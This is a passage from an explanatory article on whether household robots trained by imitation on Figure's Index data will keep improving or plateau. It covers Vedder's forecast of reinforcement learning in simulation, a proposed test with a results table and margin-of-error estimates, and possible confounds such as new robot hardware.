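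A third possibility is that robots will need another method as well as imitation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robots will develop as large language models did, through large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Vedder expects robots to practise in simulations built from real situations, where they could drop a duvet thousands of times without anyone having to reset the bed.

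Vedder also explains that more web text kept improving language models for years because, once duplicates were removed, nearly every new page contained something the model had not seen. Index can work the same way as long as new contributors bring new homes, objects and ways of moving. If they stopped doing so, a plateau could be due to a lack of variety rather than a limit of imitation itself.

The next test could help distinguish between the forecasts if Figure used a new set of homes and otherwise changed only the amount of Index data, keeping the task data, robot, chores and scoring rules the same.

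| Observation | Favours steady improvement | Favours a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after a large increase in Index data | Rises to 70% or more | Stays close to 56% |
| Action-prediction loss | Falls while the success rate rises | Falls while the success rate hardly changes |
| Causes of failure | Most causes become rarer | A few causes persist, such as falls or a weak grip |

With 420 trials of each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points if all trials were independent, and about ten points if trials in the same home had a correlation of 0.1. A rise from 56% to 60% would therefore support neither forecast, while a rise to 70% would be hard to attribute to luck. If several much larger models all stayed near 60%, that would be good evidence of a plateau.

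Other changes could easily confuse the comparison. Figure is working on a new robot, Figure 04. If the company tested a larger model on better hands, or also added reinforcement learning, nobody could tell which change had helped. Any improvement would still benefit customers, but it wouldn't confirm that generalization is mainly a data problem.

Ensslen's position is harder to test because he requires success every time. Even a 95% success rate would fall short of his standard, although it would be strong evidence against a plateau near 50%. He could make his claim about imitation learning testable by naming a success rate he thinks the method can't reach in new homes, however much data Figure collects.
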